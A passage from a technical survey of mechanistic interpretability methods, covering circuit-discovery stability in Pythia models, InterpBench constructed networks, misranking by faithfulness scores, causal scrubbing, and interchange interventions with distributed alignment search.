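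The circuits contain quite different edges, however, as the similarity columns show.

| Model | Similarity, same band | Similarity, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

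Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band. The difference is statistically reliable in all five models, so word frequency affects which edges ACDC keeps. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words are also bigger. These results alone don't show that language models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

The accuracy columns are evidence against this. A circuit found on one band works almost as well on the others. The paper calls this "phantom specialization", meaning that the circuits look specialised but do the same job. Repeated runs on the same band show the same pattern. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit worked as well on the other runs' prompts as on its own. The researchers also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts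 from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

I would not call the circuits for rare and common words fully interchangeable. In Pythia 1.4B, the rare-word circuits reached 92% accuracy on common words, but the common-word circuits reached only 72% on rare words. The paper's explanation is that the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges of the common-word circuits. That may be right, but the extra edges would still be helping with rare words.

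Circuits also have a small advantage, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, on their own band. It disappears under zero ablation, which the researchers take as a sign that resampling caused it. But zero ablation left the larger models near chance, where no circuit could have had much of an advantage. Mean ablation kept the models working better and gave no significant advantage, which is somewhat stronger evidence that resampling was the cause.

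The researchers summarize their results with a measure called transfer efficiency. They take the edges that all five conditions share (the core), add the edges "specific" to one band, and divide the gain in accuracy on other bands by the gain on that band. The result is 81% to 97%. In every model, though, the gain on the circuit's own band equals the whole gap in accuracy between the core and the full circuit, while elsewhere the paper reports that edges found for only one band add almost nothing. The test may therefore have added all of the circuit's edges outside the core. If so, transfer efficiency only restates the accuracies in the table, which support the main conclusion anyway.

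### What source-level evaluation would have hidden

At edge level, the core of Pythia 1.4B gets 12% of prompts right. Source-level evaluation, which keeps all outgoing connections, adds 85 percentage points. The increase is smaller in the other models, down to 22 points in the smallest model. The core is an incomplete circuit, so whole circuits may not gain as much.

Still, source-level evaluation alone would have suggested that the shared edges are nearly sufficient, whereas edge-level evaluation shows that they must be combined with edges that vary between circuits. Adding the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in the four larger models.

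### Could the tests have found a real difference?

Failing to find separate mechanisms is informative only if the method can find them when they exist. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. If a prompt begins with one cue, the model has to copy a word from the prompt. If it begins with the other cue, the model has to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training.

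Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the later layers broke copying but left the memorised answers intact, and ablating the MLP blocks did the reverse. The researchers had therefore established, before running any circuit search, that these six models had two mechanisms in different places.

The method detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an average similarity of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had a similarity of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone, and their accuracy on the other rule's prompts was 58%.

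This control makes the main result much more convincing, but it is an easy case because one rule depended on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. A trained language model might well have two mechanisms that share most of their parts. The transfer test could also miss advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

A more serious limitation is that ACDC made a single decision about each edge for all token positions. If rare and common words used the same edge at different positions, their circuits would still look alike and transfer well. The study also did not examine learned features, which might differ inside a component that both circuits share.

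The evidence comes from one model family and mostly from one discovery method. In a check with EAP-IG, which chose rather different edges, circuits had an advantage of at most 4.6 points on their own band. Circuits also transferred well on a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with an earlier noun. Only one of the five models had a statistically significant advantage on the circuit's own band, of 1.9 points. But unlike on the first task, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models.

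### Keeping the edges that recur

The paper recommends running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. Five runs would be better for models with a billion parameters or more. In the copying study, this kind of vote raised accuracy by about 5 points. It removes edges that ACDC kept largely by chance and indicates how far to trust each edge.

Voting works poorly when a model has several good routes to the same output. If three searches each return a different route, no route gets a majority, and the vote discards all of them. Stricter voting rules make this worse. In Pythia 1.4B, the core, which keeps only the edges that appear in every condition, no longer does the task. Anyone who combines circuits by voting should therefore score the combined circuit again, since it may be one that no search returned.

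### Is there such a thing as "the circuit"?

Researchers write about "the IOI circuit" as if there were only one. The results above make this either wrong or just imprecise, depending on what one wants from an explanation.

On one view, alternative circuits and interpretations undermine the explanation. Two circuits with different edges imply different causal paths from input to output, and the same neuron can compute AND under one interpretation and OR under another. If both alternatives pass the accepted tests, passing is not evidence for one over the other. Anyone who wants to switch the behaviour off also needs to know about the other routes, as with backup heads.

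On the other view, an explanation should identify a class of circuits that do the same thing. A search returns one member of that class, so researchers should not expect a single set of edges. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept something similar, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics are based on different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If an explanation lets people predict and control the model, they may not need it to be unique.

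The second view seems right for the copying task. The previous token heads and induction heads that do the copying are almost entirely in the shared core, so the same account of copying is true of all the circuits, whichever minor edges they include. The XOR network is harder because its interpretations differ on what the neurons compute, and grouping these interpretations into one class does not settle which gate a neuron implements.

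*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives good evidence that the search is unstable and that different circuits can do the same job. It does not establish that the model has several independent ways of producing the behaviour, because different selections from one interconnected mechanism could produce the same results. Testing this would require ablating several of the alternative circuits, separately and together, to see whether the behaviour survives until all of them are ablated.

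## Testing the scores on networks whose mechanism is known

Trained language models have no known correct circuit to check a score against, so it is hard to tell whether the score is reliable. Researchers therefore build networks whose mechanism they know in advance and check whether the score ranks the true circuit above false ones. To build these networks, they either write the weights directly from a program or train a network until its parts behave like the steps of a program.

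### Writing the weights from a program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. Users write the programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can do. The compiler turns each operation that treats positions separately into an MLP block, and each operation that selects some positions and averages a value over them into an attention head.

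Miller and colleagues' compiled example comes from a program that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The program marks each position with 1 if its character is "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to the current position. Tracr represents these two steps as a graph and works out which values each step can output. It then translates each step into an MLP block or a head, arranges these in layers and fills in the weights. It gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, which here has 14: 12 for the input, one for the marks and one for the running proportion. The whole computation uses one MLP block, which computes the marks, and one head, which averages them.

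A compiled network has a known mechanism to check results against, but trained networks look very different. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and that its features never share dimensions. A discovery method could do well on such a network for reasons that don't help with a trained one.

### Training a network to contain a circuit

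InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained by gradient descent to contain specified circuits. Of these circuits, 85 come from Tracr programs and one is a simplified IOI circuit.

The training pairs each step of the program with components of the new network. It then takes two prompts, a base $b$ and a source $s$, runs the program on $b$, and replaces the value of one step with its value on $s$. It makes the same replacement in the paired components and penalises the network if its output differs from the program's. An earlier training method stopped there, so components with no paired step could still take part in the computation. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for those components. With $H$ for the program and $N$ for the network, the two penalties are

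$$L_{\text{match}} = \sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(H_{V\leftarrow s}(b),\,N_{\Pi(V)\leftarrow s}(b)\big) \qquad L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\,N_{U\leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

Here $V$ is a step, $\Pi(V)$ the components paired with it, $U$ a component paired with no step, and $y_b$ the correct output for $b$. The arrow means "takes its value from the source prompt".

Without the second penalty, components outside the intended circuit often changed the output. Adding the penalty largely prevented this. In the 16 networks that Gupta and colleagues tested most closely, resampling any one outside component changed at most 9% of outputs, and usually none.

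Zero ablation gave different results. In one network, setting a component outside the circuit to zero changed every output. Training only ensures that the contribution of these components is the same on every task prompt, and the network may not work properly without it. As in the compiled example, the right circuit depends on the kind of ablation.

The training also swaps whole components, so it does not directly enforce which connections between them carry the information. The answer key is therefore more reliable for components than for connections.

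### Counting right and wrong edges

When the true circuit is known, researchers can check a discovery method's output edge by edge. The true positive rate is the share of the true circuit's edges that the method found. The false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. Loosening the cutoff on the edges' importance scores raises both rates from 0 to 1, and plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a random true edge gets a higher importance score than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

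AUROC can make a method look better than it is when true edges are rare. Suppose 20 of a network's 1,000 edges belong to the circuit, and a method returns 18 of them along with 49 others. Its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is only 5%. But its precision, the share of returned edges that are right, is only 27%, which makes the problem clear.

On the 16 networks, ACDC recovered edges significantly better than subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep. Conmy and colleagues had tested both methods on a handful of tasks, most of which had circuits published by human researchers, and could not tell which of the two was better. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly.

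Mueller and colleagues trained a similar network on IOI for their benchmark. The table shows edge recovery on that network next to CMD on GPT-2 small. CMD is the distance from perfect faithfulness across circuit sizes.

| Method | AUROC, constructed network (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
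| EAP, corrupted prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, averaging between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Exact patching has the best CMD but the worst edge recovery, well below random. The low recovery may be due to too few examples, as may the method's poor result on Qwen. The two columns also come from different networks, only one of which was constructed, so we can't tell from the table which score is wrong. But a good CMD on GPT-2 small does not guarantee that a method will find the right edges in other networks.

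Published circuits are a weaker standard than constructed networks for judging whether a method finds the right components, as Gupta and colleagues show. They resampled each component of GPT-2 small on 10,000 IOI prompts, and some components outside the published circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Resampling the first MLP block, which the published circuit of attention heads leaves out, changed the output 99.9% of the time. A method that finds this block therefore gets a lower score, even though the model depends on it.

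### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Edge recovery tests the discovery method, whereas *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the faithfulness score by checking which of two equal-sized circuits it ranks higher. The tests cover ten InterpBench networks and four tasks with published circuits: IOI, Greater-than, Docstring, and a task in which GPT-2 small completes acronyms.

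Their faithfulness score $F$ is the negative KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, averaged over 100 validation prompts. They computed it under resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation. Their measure of quality, $Q$, comes from 100 other prompts. It is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, mistakes included, while everything outside the circuit is resampled. (For Greater-than, $Q$ is instead the share of completions with a late enough year.) A pair is misranked if

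$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

so that the circuit with worse answers, $W$, has the better faithfulness score.

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues edited each reference circuit directly, without using a discovery method. They replaced randomly chosen parts with an equal number from outside the circuit. The edits ranged from a single part to 75% of the circuit, usually with 30 versions of each size. Under resampling, the score misranked 3.7% of all pairs of edited circuits from the fourteen tasks, compared with 8.3% under mean ablation and 33.0% under zero ablation.

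Some of the errors under zero ablation were severe. On one InterpBench network, 72% of the edited circuits scored above the true circuit, although they matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. Under resampling, an edited circuit scored above its reference in only 81 of 2,399 comparisons, and in none of those did it match the model's answers less often by 5 percentage points or more.

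The second experiment used circuits from four discovery methods, each cut to the size of the reference. Edge-SP is subnetwork probing applied to edges. For the four tasks with published circuits, the table shows how often KL faithfulness misranked two circuits from the same method.

| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
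| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |
| All four | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |

These percentages include pairs with equal $Q$, which make up 15% of the pairs and cannot be misranked. Without them, the overall misranking rates rise to about 21%, 33% and 49%, so under zero ablation the score did hardly better than chance.

The rates are higher among discovered circuits because a discovery method tends to return circuits of similar quality, which are hard to tell apart, while random edits produce many badly damaged circuits that are easy to tell from good ones. The higher rates therefore do not mean that discovery itself worsens the problem.

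### How much the misrankings matter

Many of the misrankings under resampling are small. Among the edited circuits, the median loss in $Q$ was 1.0 percentage point for the tasks with published circuits and 0.5 for InterpBench, compared with about 14 points for both under zero ablation. Among the discovered circuits for the published tasks, the median loss under resampling was 0.67 points. For IOI, $Q$ is calculated from 100 prompts with three sources of replacement values each, so 0.67 points amounts to two answers out of 300. A new set of prompts could easily reverse such a difference.

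Under resampling, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs of edited circuits on the published tasks (12%) differed by at least 5 points, compared with 36 of the 959 misranked pairs of discovered circuits (4%). Someone who uses KL faithfulness under resampling to choose between two outputs of the same method will therefore rarely pick a much worse one, at least on these tasks.

$Q$ and KL would sometimes disagree even with unlimited data, because $Q$ counts matching answers and KL compares whole distributions. Suppose there are only two possible names, and the model gives Mary a probability of 0.51 on one prompt and 0.99 on another. Circuit $W$ gives her 0.49 and 0.99, and circuit $B$ gives her 0.51 and 0.70. Only $B$ picks the model's answer on both prompts, so its $Q$ is 100% and $W$'s is 50%. But the average KL divergence is about 0.0004 for $W$ and 0.15 for $B$. Ranking $W$ above $B$ counts as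 a misranking, although $W$ is clearly closer to the model's probabilities. Which circuit is better depends on whether one wants to explain only the model's answers or also its confidence.

Geng and colleagues found similar misranking rates with logit difference and probability difference. This is weaker support than it seems, because they used the circuit's margin for the right answer without comparing it to the model's. A circuit with a larger margin than the model's therefore gets a better score, which is a different fault from the one they attribute to KL.

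A more basic difficulty is that $Q$ is itself measured under resampling. When KL under zero ablation disagrees with $Q$, part of the disagreement arises because the two kinds of ablation are known to give different results. The high rates show that zero ablation predicts behaviour under resampling badly. To conclude from them that zero ablation is wrong, one must already accept resampling as the standard. The comparison on the InterpBench networks also favours resampling, because training made components outside the circuit harmless under resampling but not under zero ablation.

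A higher $Q$ also doesn't mean that a circuit is closer to the true mechanism. On nine of the ten InterpBench networks, the EAP-IG circuits had a higher average $Q$ than the true circuit, and on the tenth both had 100%. On one network, edited circuits missing 75% of the true circuit's edges still agreed with the model 90% of the time. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the failure they showed was in ranking circuits by behaviour, not by mechanism.

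The reference circuits also need to be interpreted with care. To reproduce how InterpBench runs its circuits, Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing connection of each component, which took one circuit from 30 edges to 587. Many edges in these source-level circuits may carry nothing useful. The published Docstring circuit, with 24 edges, has a $Q$ of only 34%. ACDC's circuits averaged 36% and Edge-SP's 37%, so on this task even the better of two circuits usually gets most answers wrong.

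### Restoring the surrounding signals

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so those components compute something different from what they compute in the intact model. One circuit may therefore score higher than another because the replacement values disrupt it less, even if it doesn't describe the model any better.

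To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that KL misranked on both the validation and the held-out prompts, half from the published tasks and half from InterpBench. The two circuits in each pair differed in $Q$ by at least 0.5 points. They then restored some of the signals that the ablation had replaced to their values in the intact model on the same prompt. The circuits and all other replacements stayed the same.

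They grouped the excluded connections by the component that receives them and tried restoring 80%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups, with ten random selections at each level. A pair counted as repaired if at least one selection reversed the ranking on both the validation prompts and the held-out prompts. This happened for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically one receiving component with 17 connections.

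The result shows that the ranking of two circuits can depend on a few signals from outside them. It is weaker evidence that the distortion had favoured the wrong circuit. Restoring all the excluded signals would make both circuits reproduce the full model exactly, so a large restoration shrinks the difference between them and could easily change their order. The search tried up to 50 selections of signals per pair. If each selection ranked the two circuits at random, ten selections would produce at least one reversal 99.9% of the time. The held-out check rules out reversals that depend on particular prompts, but a selection that happens to favour one circuit could also favour it on new prompts.

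Geng and colleagues did not test how often the same search spoils the ranking of pairs that KL had ranked correctly. If it did so nearly as often, the 96 reversals would show only that rankings are easy to change. Geng and colleagues also ran no matched random controls. They note that restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute itself, so they don't propose restoration as a new score.

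### What carries over to trained models

A clear failure on a constructed network is enough to show that a score can fail. If zero ablation ranks a circuit above the true one even though that circuit gives far worse answers, then a high score under zero ablation is not enough to show that a circuit in GPT-2 small is the right one.

The misranking rates don't carry over as well. Among discovered circuits, KL under resampling misranked 8.7% of pairs on the InterpBench networks, about half the rate on the tasks with published circuits. Part of the gap comes from ties in $Q$, which make up 38% of the InterpBench pairs. Without ties, the rates are about 14% on InterpBench and 21% on the tasks with published circuits. The tasks and circuits also differ, so the rest of the gap can't be attributed to how the networks were made.

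It is also risky to assume that rankings of discovery methods on constructed networks will hold for other models, since a method can evidently fail because of how someone constructed the network. Plain EAP did badly on InterpBench, and Gupta and colleagues think the very small gradients in their networks could explain this. The gradients may be small because they trained the networks to 100% on both kinds of swap. On several pretrained models in MIB, EAP was about as good as EAP-IG. These results cast some doubt on Gupta and colleagues' description of InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, in which a method that fails on such small networks will not give faithful results on large language models.

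Success on InterpBench networks transfers poorly to language models for other reasons too. Each network performs a single task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many. The strict training also penalises components outside the circuit that influence the output, so it presumably removes the kind of backup parts that complicate necessity tests in GPT-2 small. The networks also have so few features that Gupta and colleagues did not try sparse autoencoders on them.

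It makes sense to compare two circuits of the same size in a trained model by both KL divergence and answer agreement, measured on fresh prompts under the kind of ablation the claim is about. If the two measures give opposite rankings and agreement differs by only a point or so on 100 prompts, it is best to treat the circuits as tied.

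## Testing a claim about what the circuit computes

The scores described so far help judge which parts of a network belong in a circuit. To test a claim about what those parts compute, researchers use it to predict what should happen when they swap activations between prompts.

For example, Wang and colleagues claim that the S-inhibition heads mostly pass on where John occurred, and hardly which name it was. If so, GPT-2 small should still answer "Mary" when one replaces their activations with those from "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", because the repeated name is in the same place. If the activations come from a sentence beginning "When Tom and Alice", the model should shift towards "John". Causal scrubbing makes swaps like the first, which should not change the output. Interchange interventions also make swaps like the second, which should change it in a predicted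 way.

### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues presented the method in 2022 in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. (Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on AI safety.) It makes every swap that the hypothesis permits, all at once:

1. Write the hypothesis as a graph in which each node computes some simple quantity.
2. Match each node to a part of the network. Any part without a match is, according to the hypothesis, unimportant for the behaviour.
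3. Pick a reference prompt and work backwards from the output. For each matched part, choose a random prompt on which the hypothesis gives that node the same value as before. Then do the same for the parts that feed into it, until you reach the input. Unmatched parts take their activations from random prompts.
4. Compute the loss, which measures how far the output is from the reference prompt's correct answer. Repeat this for many prompts and average.

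Suppose a network receives three numbers and should output "yes" if the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D outputs "yes" if either check succeeds, while part C and the third number don't matter. If the reference input is (5, 6, 7), the test can replace A's first number with the 8 from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. Under the hypothesis, the other two numbers don't affect A, so they can come from another input, such as (2, 9, 1). A then runs on (8, 9, 1), while B and C get their own substitute inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network still outputs "yes".

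If two later parts take input from the same component, each may receive a different substitute for it. Testing one of Redwood's hypotheses mixed up to 51 inputs in a single run. A more specific hypothesis usually permits more swaps and is less likely to pass. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters permits no swaps and always passes, so a score means little unless you know how specific the hypothesis is.

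The result is the share of the loss that the scrubbed network recovers:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs among the prompts, so they are unrelated to the right answers. If the full model has a loss of 1.0, the randomised one 3.0 and the scrubbed one 1.4, the hypothesis recovers $(3.0 - 1.4)/(3.0 - 1.0) = 80\%$.

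### A bracket checker and induction heads

Redwood Research used the method to test three claims from an earlier analysis of a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The first is that two heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing ones, while a third head checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The other two claims are more detailed, one covering where the first two heads get their information and the other covering what the third head reads at each position.

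The hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss with the detail about the first two heads, 84% with the detail about the third head instead, and 72% with both. The researchers concluded that their account was reasonably accurate but subtly wrong in several ways.

These percentages make the results look better than they are. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.57. The scrubbed network that recovered 72% had a loss of 1.22, about twice as high. The published figures imply a randomised loss of about 4.4, and on that scale the model that ignores its input would recover about 87%. One of the researchers pointed out the comparison with such a model and defended the result, arguing that scrubbing keeps the network's very confident outputs, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. That is a fair defence,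 but it also shows that a score of zero on this scale means doing much worse than a model that ignores its input.

The second test concerned induction heads in a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position and copies a value from wherever they match. On the usual account, when the text contains "A B" and then "A" again, the query is the current token A, the key at B records that the token before it was A, and the value is B. This account recovered only 35% of the loss on web text where induction tends to help.

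The researchers then revised the hypothesis to let more information through. The head could now match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and the query and value could also use what the first layer had computed at their own positions. The revision also accounted separately for three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token. It recovered 86%. This is probably the best argument for the method, because the score showed that a simple explanation many people had accepted left out most of what the heads do, and it showed which changes helped.

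The 86% score is harder to interpret. A coauthor later wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret these numbers. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct, but he couldn't tell whether a lower score meant that an explanation was mostly right or basically useless. He suggested judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs on which the network fails. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research considers the poor scores the work's main contribution, and the group gave up interpretability research a few months later. Others have since used scrubbing with some success, mostly on very small models.

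### How a false hypothesis can pass

The score often works as intended on networks with a known mechanism. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* describes a test on a program that adds four digits from left to right. The researchers wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each order of addition. Hypotheses that only swapped the first two digits got a loss of zero, because the first sum is the same either way. The loss rose as the claimed order differed more from the true one.

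But false hypotheses can get perfect scores too. Suppose a network is meant to add three digits and a final number that is either 1 or −1, but always answers 2 too high, so its average error is 2. To test the false hypothesis that the network ignores the final number, scrubbing replaces that number with 1 or −1 at random. Half the time, the replacement matches the original and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time, −1 replaces 1 and the error falls to 0. In the remaining quarter, 1 replaces −1 and the error rises to 4. The average is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

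This is the same problem as the errors that cancel in average faithfulness. It arises most easily when the network is bad at the task, because then a swap can improve some answers and make up for the ones it spoils. In this example, looking at individual prompts reveals it immediately. (The same post has an even simpler example, in which a network returns the first of two bits, the task is XOR, and the hypothesis says the network returns the second bit. The loss is 0.5 before and after scrubbing. But it is also 0.5 with random labels, so the recovered share is zero divided by zero and not really 100%.)

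Part of a network's output may be random interference between features, which may have nothing to do with why the network does well. A prompt-by-prompt comparison would penalise a hypothesis for failing to reproduce that interference, which is a reason to use the average instead.

A hypothesis can also pass because it doesn't specify every step of the computation. A program that tests whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ gives the same answers for positive numbers as one that tests whether $x_0 > x_1$. If the hypothesis treats the whole comparison as a single node, scrubbing can't distinguish the two. The test is right to pass both, since a one-node hypothesis makes no claim about the steps inside. But readers can easily mistake the node's label for a description of those steps, and the two programs may disagree on inputs outside the test data.

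Redwood Research also notes that if two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing accepts a hypothesis that names the wrong one. As with faithfulness, a hypothesis can also look better than it is by leaving out parts such as the negative name movers, because scrubbing then removes their harmful effect. As a remedy, Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever this changes the result most. A hypothesis that passes only because it is vague should then fail.

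### Interchange interventions

Scrubbing relies on swaps that should make no difference. Causal abstraction is based on a stronger prediction, that a swap will change the answer to a particular value. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a common theory for much of mechanistic interpretability, including activation patching and causal scrubbing.

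Take a network that adds three numbers, $a + b + c$. The hypothesis is that it first computes $S = a + b$, stores $S$ in a certain group of neurons, and then adds $c$. To test it, one needs two inputs:

- The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which $S = 3$ and the answer is 6.
- The source input is (4, 6, 9), for which $S = 10$ and the answer is 19.

If the algorithm runs on the base input but takes $S$ from the source, it returns $10 + 3 = 13$. If patching those neurons from the source run into the base run makes the network output 13 too, the hypothesis passes one test. The output would instead be $1 + 6 + 3 = 10$ if the neurons hold only $b$, 12 if they hold $c$, and still 6 if the rest of the network doesn't use them.

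Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. If this happens for 90 of 100 pairs of inputs, the IIA is 0.90. Each pair counts separately, so errors can't cancel. But IIA depends only on the network's top answer, not on how confident the network is.

An IIA above zero may also mean little. If the variable has only two values, as when the hypothesis is about the order of the names in an IOI sentence, about half of all random pairs have the same value. The algorithm predicts that the swap won't change the answer for these pairs. A group of neurons that the rest of the network doesn't use passes all of those tests if the network does the task correctly, so its IIA is about 0.5. Reporting the accuracy separately for pairs where the answer should change avoids this problem.

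### Learning where a variable is stored

In early work, researchers had to guess which activations held a variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, because a wrong guess can make a correct algorithm look wrong. The variable may also not correspond to any particular neurons. For example, if two neurons hold $S + c$ and $S - c$, their average is $S$, even though neither neuron stores $S$ by itself.

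Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed, learns the location instead. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many dimensions the variable may occupy. DAS then multiplies the layer's activations by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates (and possibly reflects) the axes. In the new coordinates, it replaces the first few values of the base input with those of the source input, and then it rotates back:

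$$h' = R^{-1}\,\mathrm{swap}(R\,h_{\text{base}},\, R\,h_{\text{source}})$$

The rest of the network runs on $h'$. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. In the example with two neurons, a rotation by 45 degrees puts $S$ on one axis and $c$ on the other. The base activations are (6, 0). Exchanging only the coordinate for $S$ changes them to (13, 7), the activations the network would have if $S$ were 10 and $c$ were 3.

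DAS can test hypotheses that nobody could have tested by hand. But because it searches for the location with the highest score, a high score is weaker evidence than it would be for a location chosen in advance.

### A direction that the network does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how such a search can go wrong. The problem can occur in a network with only three neurons and one input $x$:

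| Neuron | Normal value | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x$ | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | $x$ | 1 |

The output is $x$, and all of it comes from neuron 3. Nothing reads neuron 1, and neuron 2 is always silent.

We now swap activations along the direction that combines neurons 1 and 2 equally. If $x$ is 1 for the base input and 5 for the source, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The swap splits the difference of 4 in neuron 1 evenly between neurons 1 and 2, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The output matches the source's for every pair of inputs, so the direction has a perfect IIA, although it doesn't include the only neuron that matters. Neuron 1 supplies the information, and the swap moves it into neuron 2, which the network never uses in an ordinary run.

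One can detect this problem by removing the part of the direction that later layers can't read and repeating the swap. This leaves only neuron 2, whose value is zero for both inputs, so the effect disappears. Makelov and colleagues reported illusions of this kind for IOI and for factual recall. They also gave an example from IOI in which a direction does seem to store the information attributed to it, so they were not arguing against swapping directions in general.

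Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because explanations that most people would find intuitive and desirable also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. (Geiger is also a co-author of the published version of the paper he was replying to, so the two sides are not as far apart as the titles suggest.)

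The reply may well be right that the definition is too broad, but that doesn't show that the direction in the three-neuron network is part of how the network normally computes its output. The direction is still a good way to control the output, and a high IIA directly supports that claim. The claim about normal operation needs additional evidence, for example that the behaviour depends on the later parts that read the direction when nobody intervenes.

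### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

DAS assumes that a variable lies along some directions in activation space, a view known as the linear representation hypothesis. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, so one could replace the matrix $R$ with any invertible function, which might find variables that the network stores in a more complicated way. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no restriction on this function, the test becomes nearly uninformative, because under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task.

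The theorem mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, and that for every possible answer, each layer has some activation that produces it. An unrestricted function can then work like a lookup table. It recognises each input by its activations and assigns it the values the algorithm's variables would have. After a swap, it looks up which answer the algorithm would give and returns an activation that makes the network produce that answer. The swap always works because the function, not the network, computes the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a function from limited data.

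Their experiments show that it can happen with ordinary training. They replaced the matrix with a reversible neural network, whose depth and width they could vary. The first task was to decide whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. On a small trained network, the best linear maps did worse in the third layer, which had seemed to show where the network keeps its intermediate results. This pattern disappeared with the reversible network, which brought IIA close to perfect in all layers. On networks with random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80%.

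The second task was IOI, with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. The two larger models had learned the task and the 31M and 70M models had not, but the map fitted the algorithm to all of them. The fit was perfect even for untrained models, and somewhat worse for the trained 31M and 70M models.

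An untrained model has no procedure for identifying indirect objects, but its activations preserve the input, which is enough for a powerful map to reach a high IIA. In the 410M model, an eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even though the model didn't begin to learn the task until around step 3,000. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

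### Restricting and checking the map

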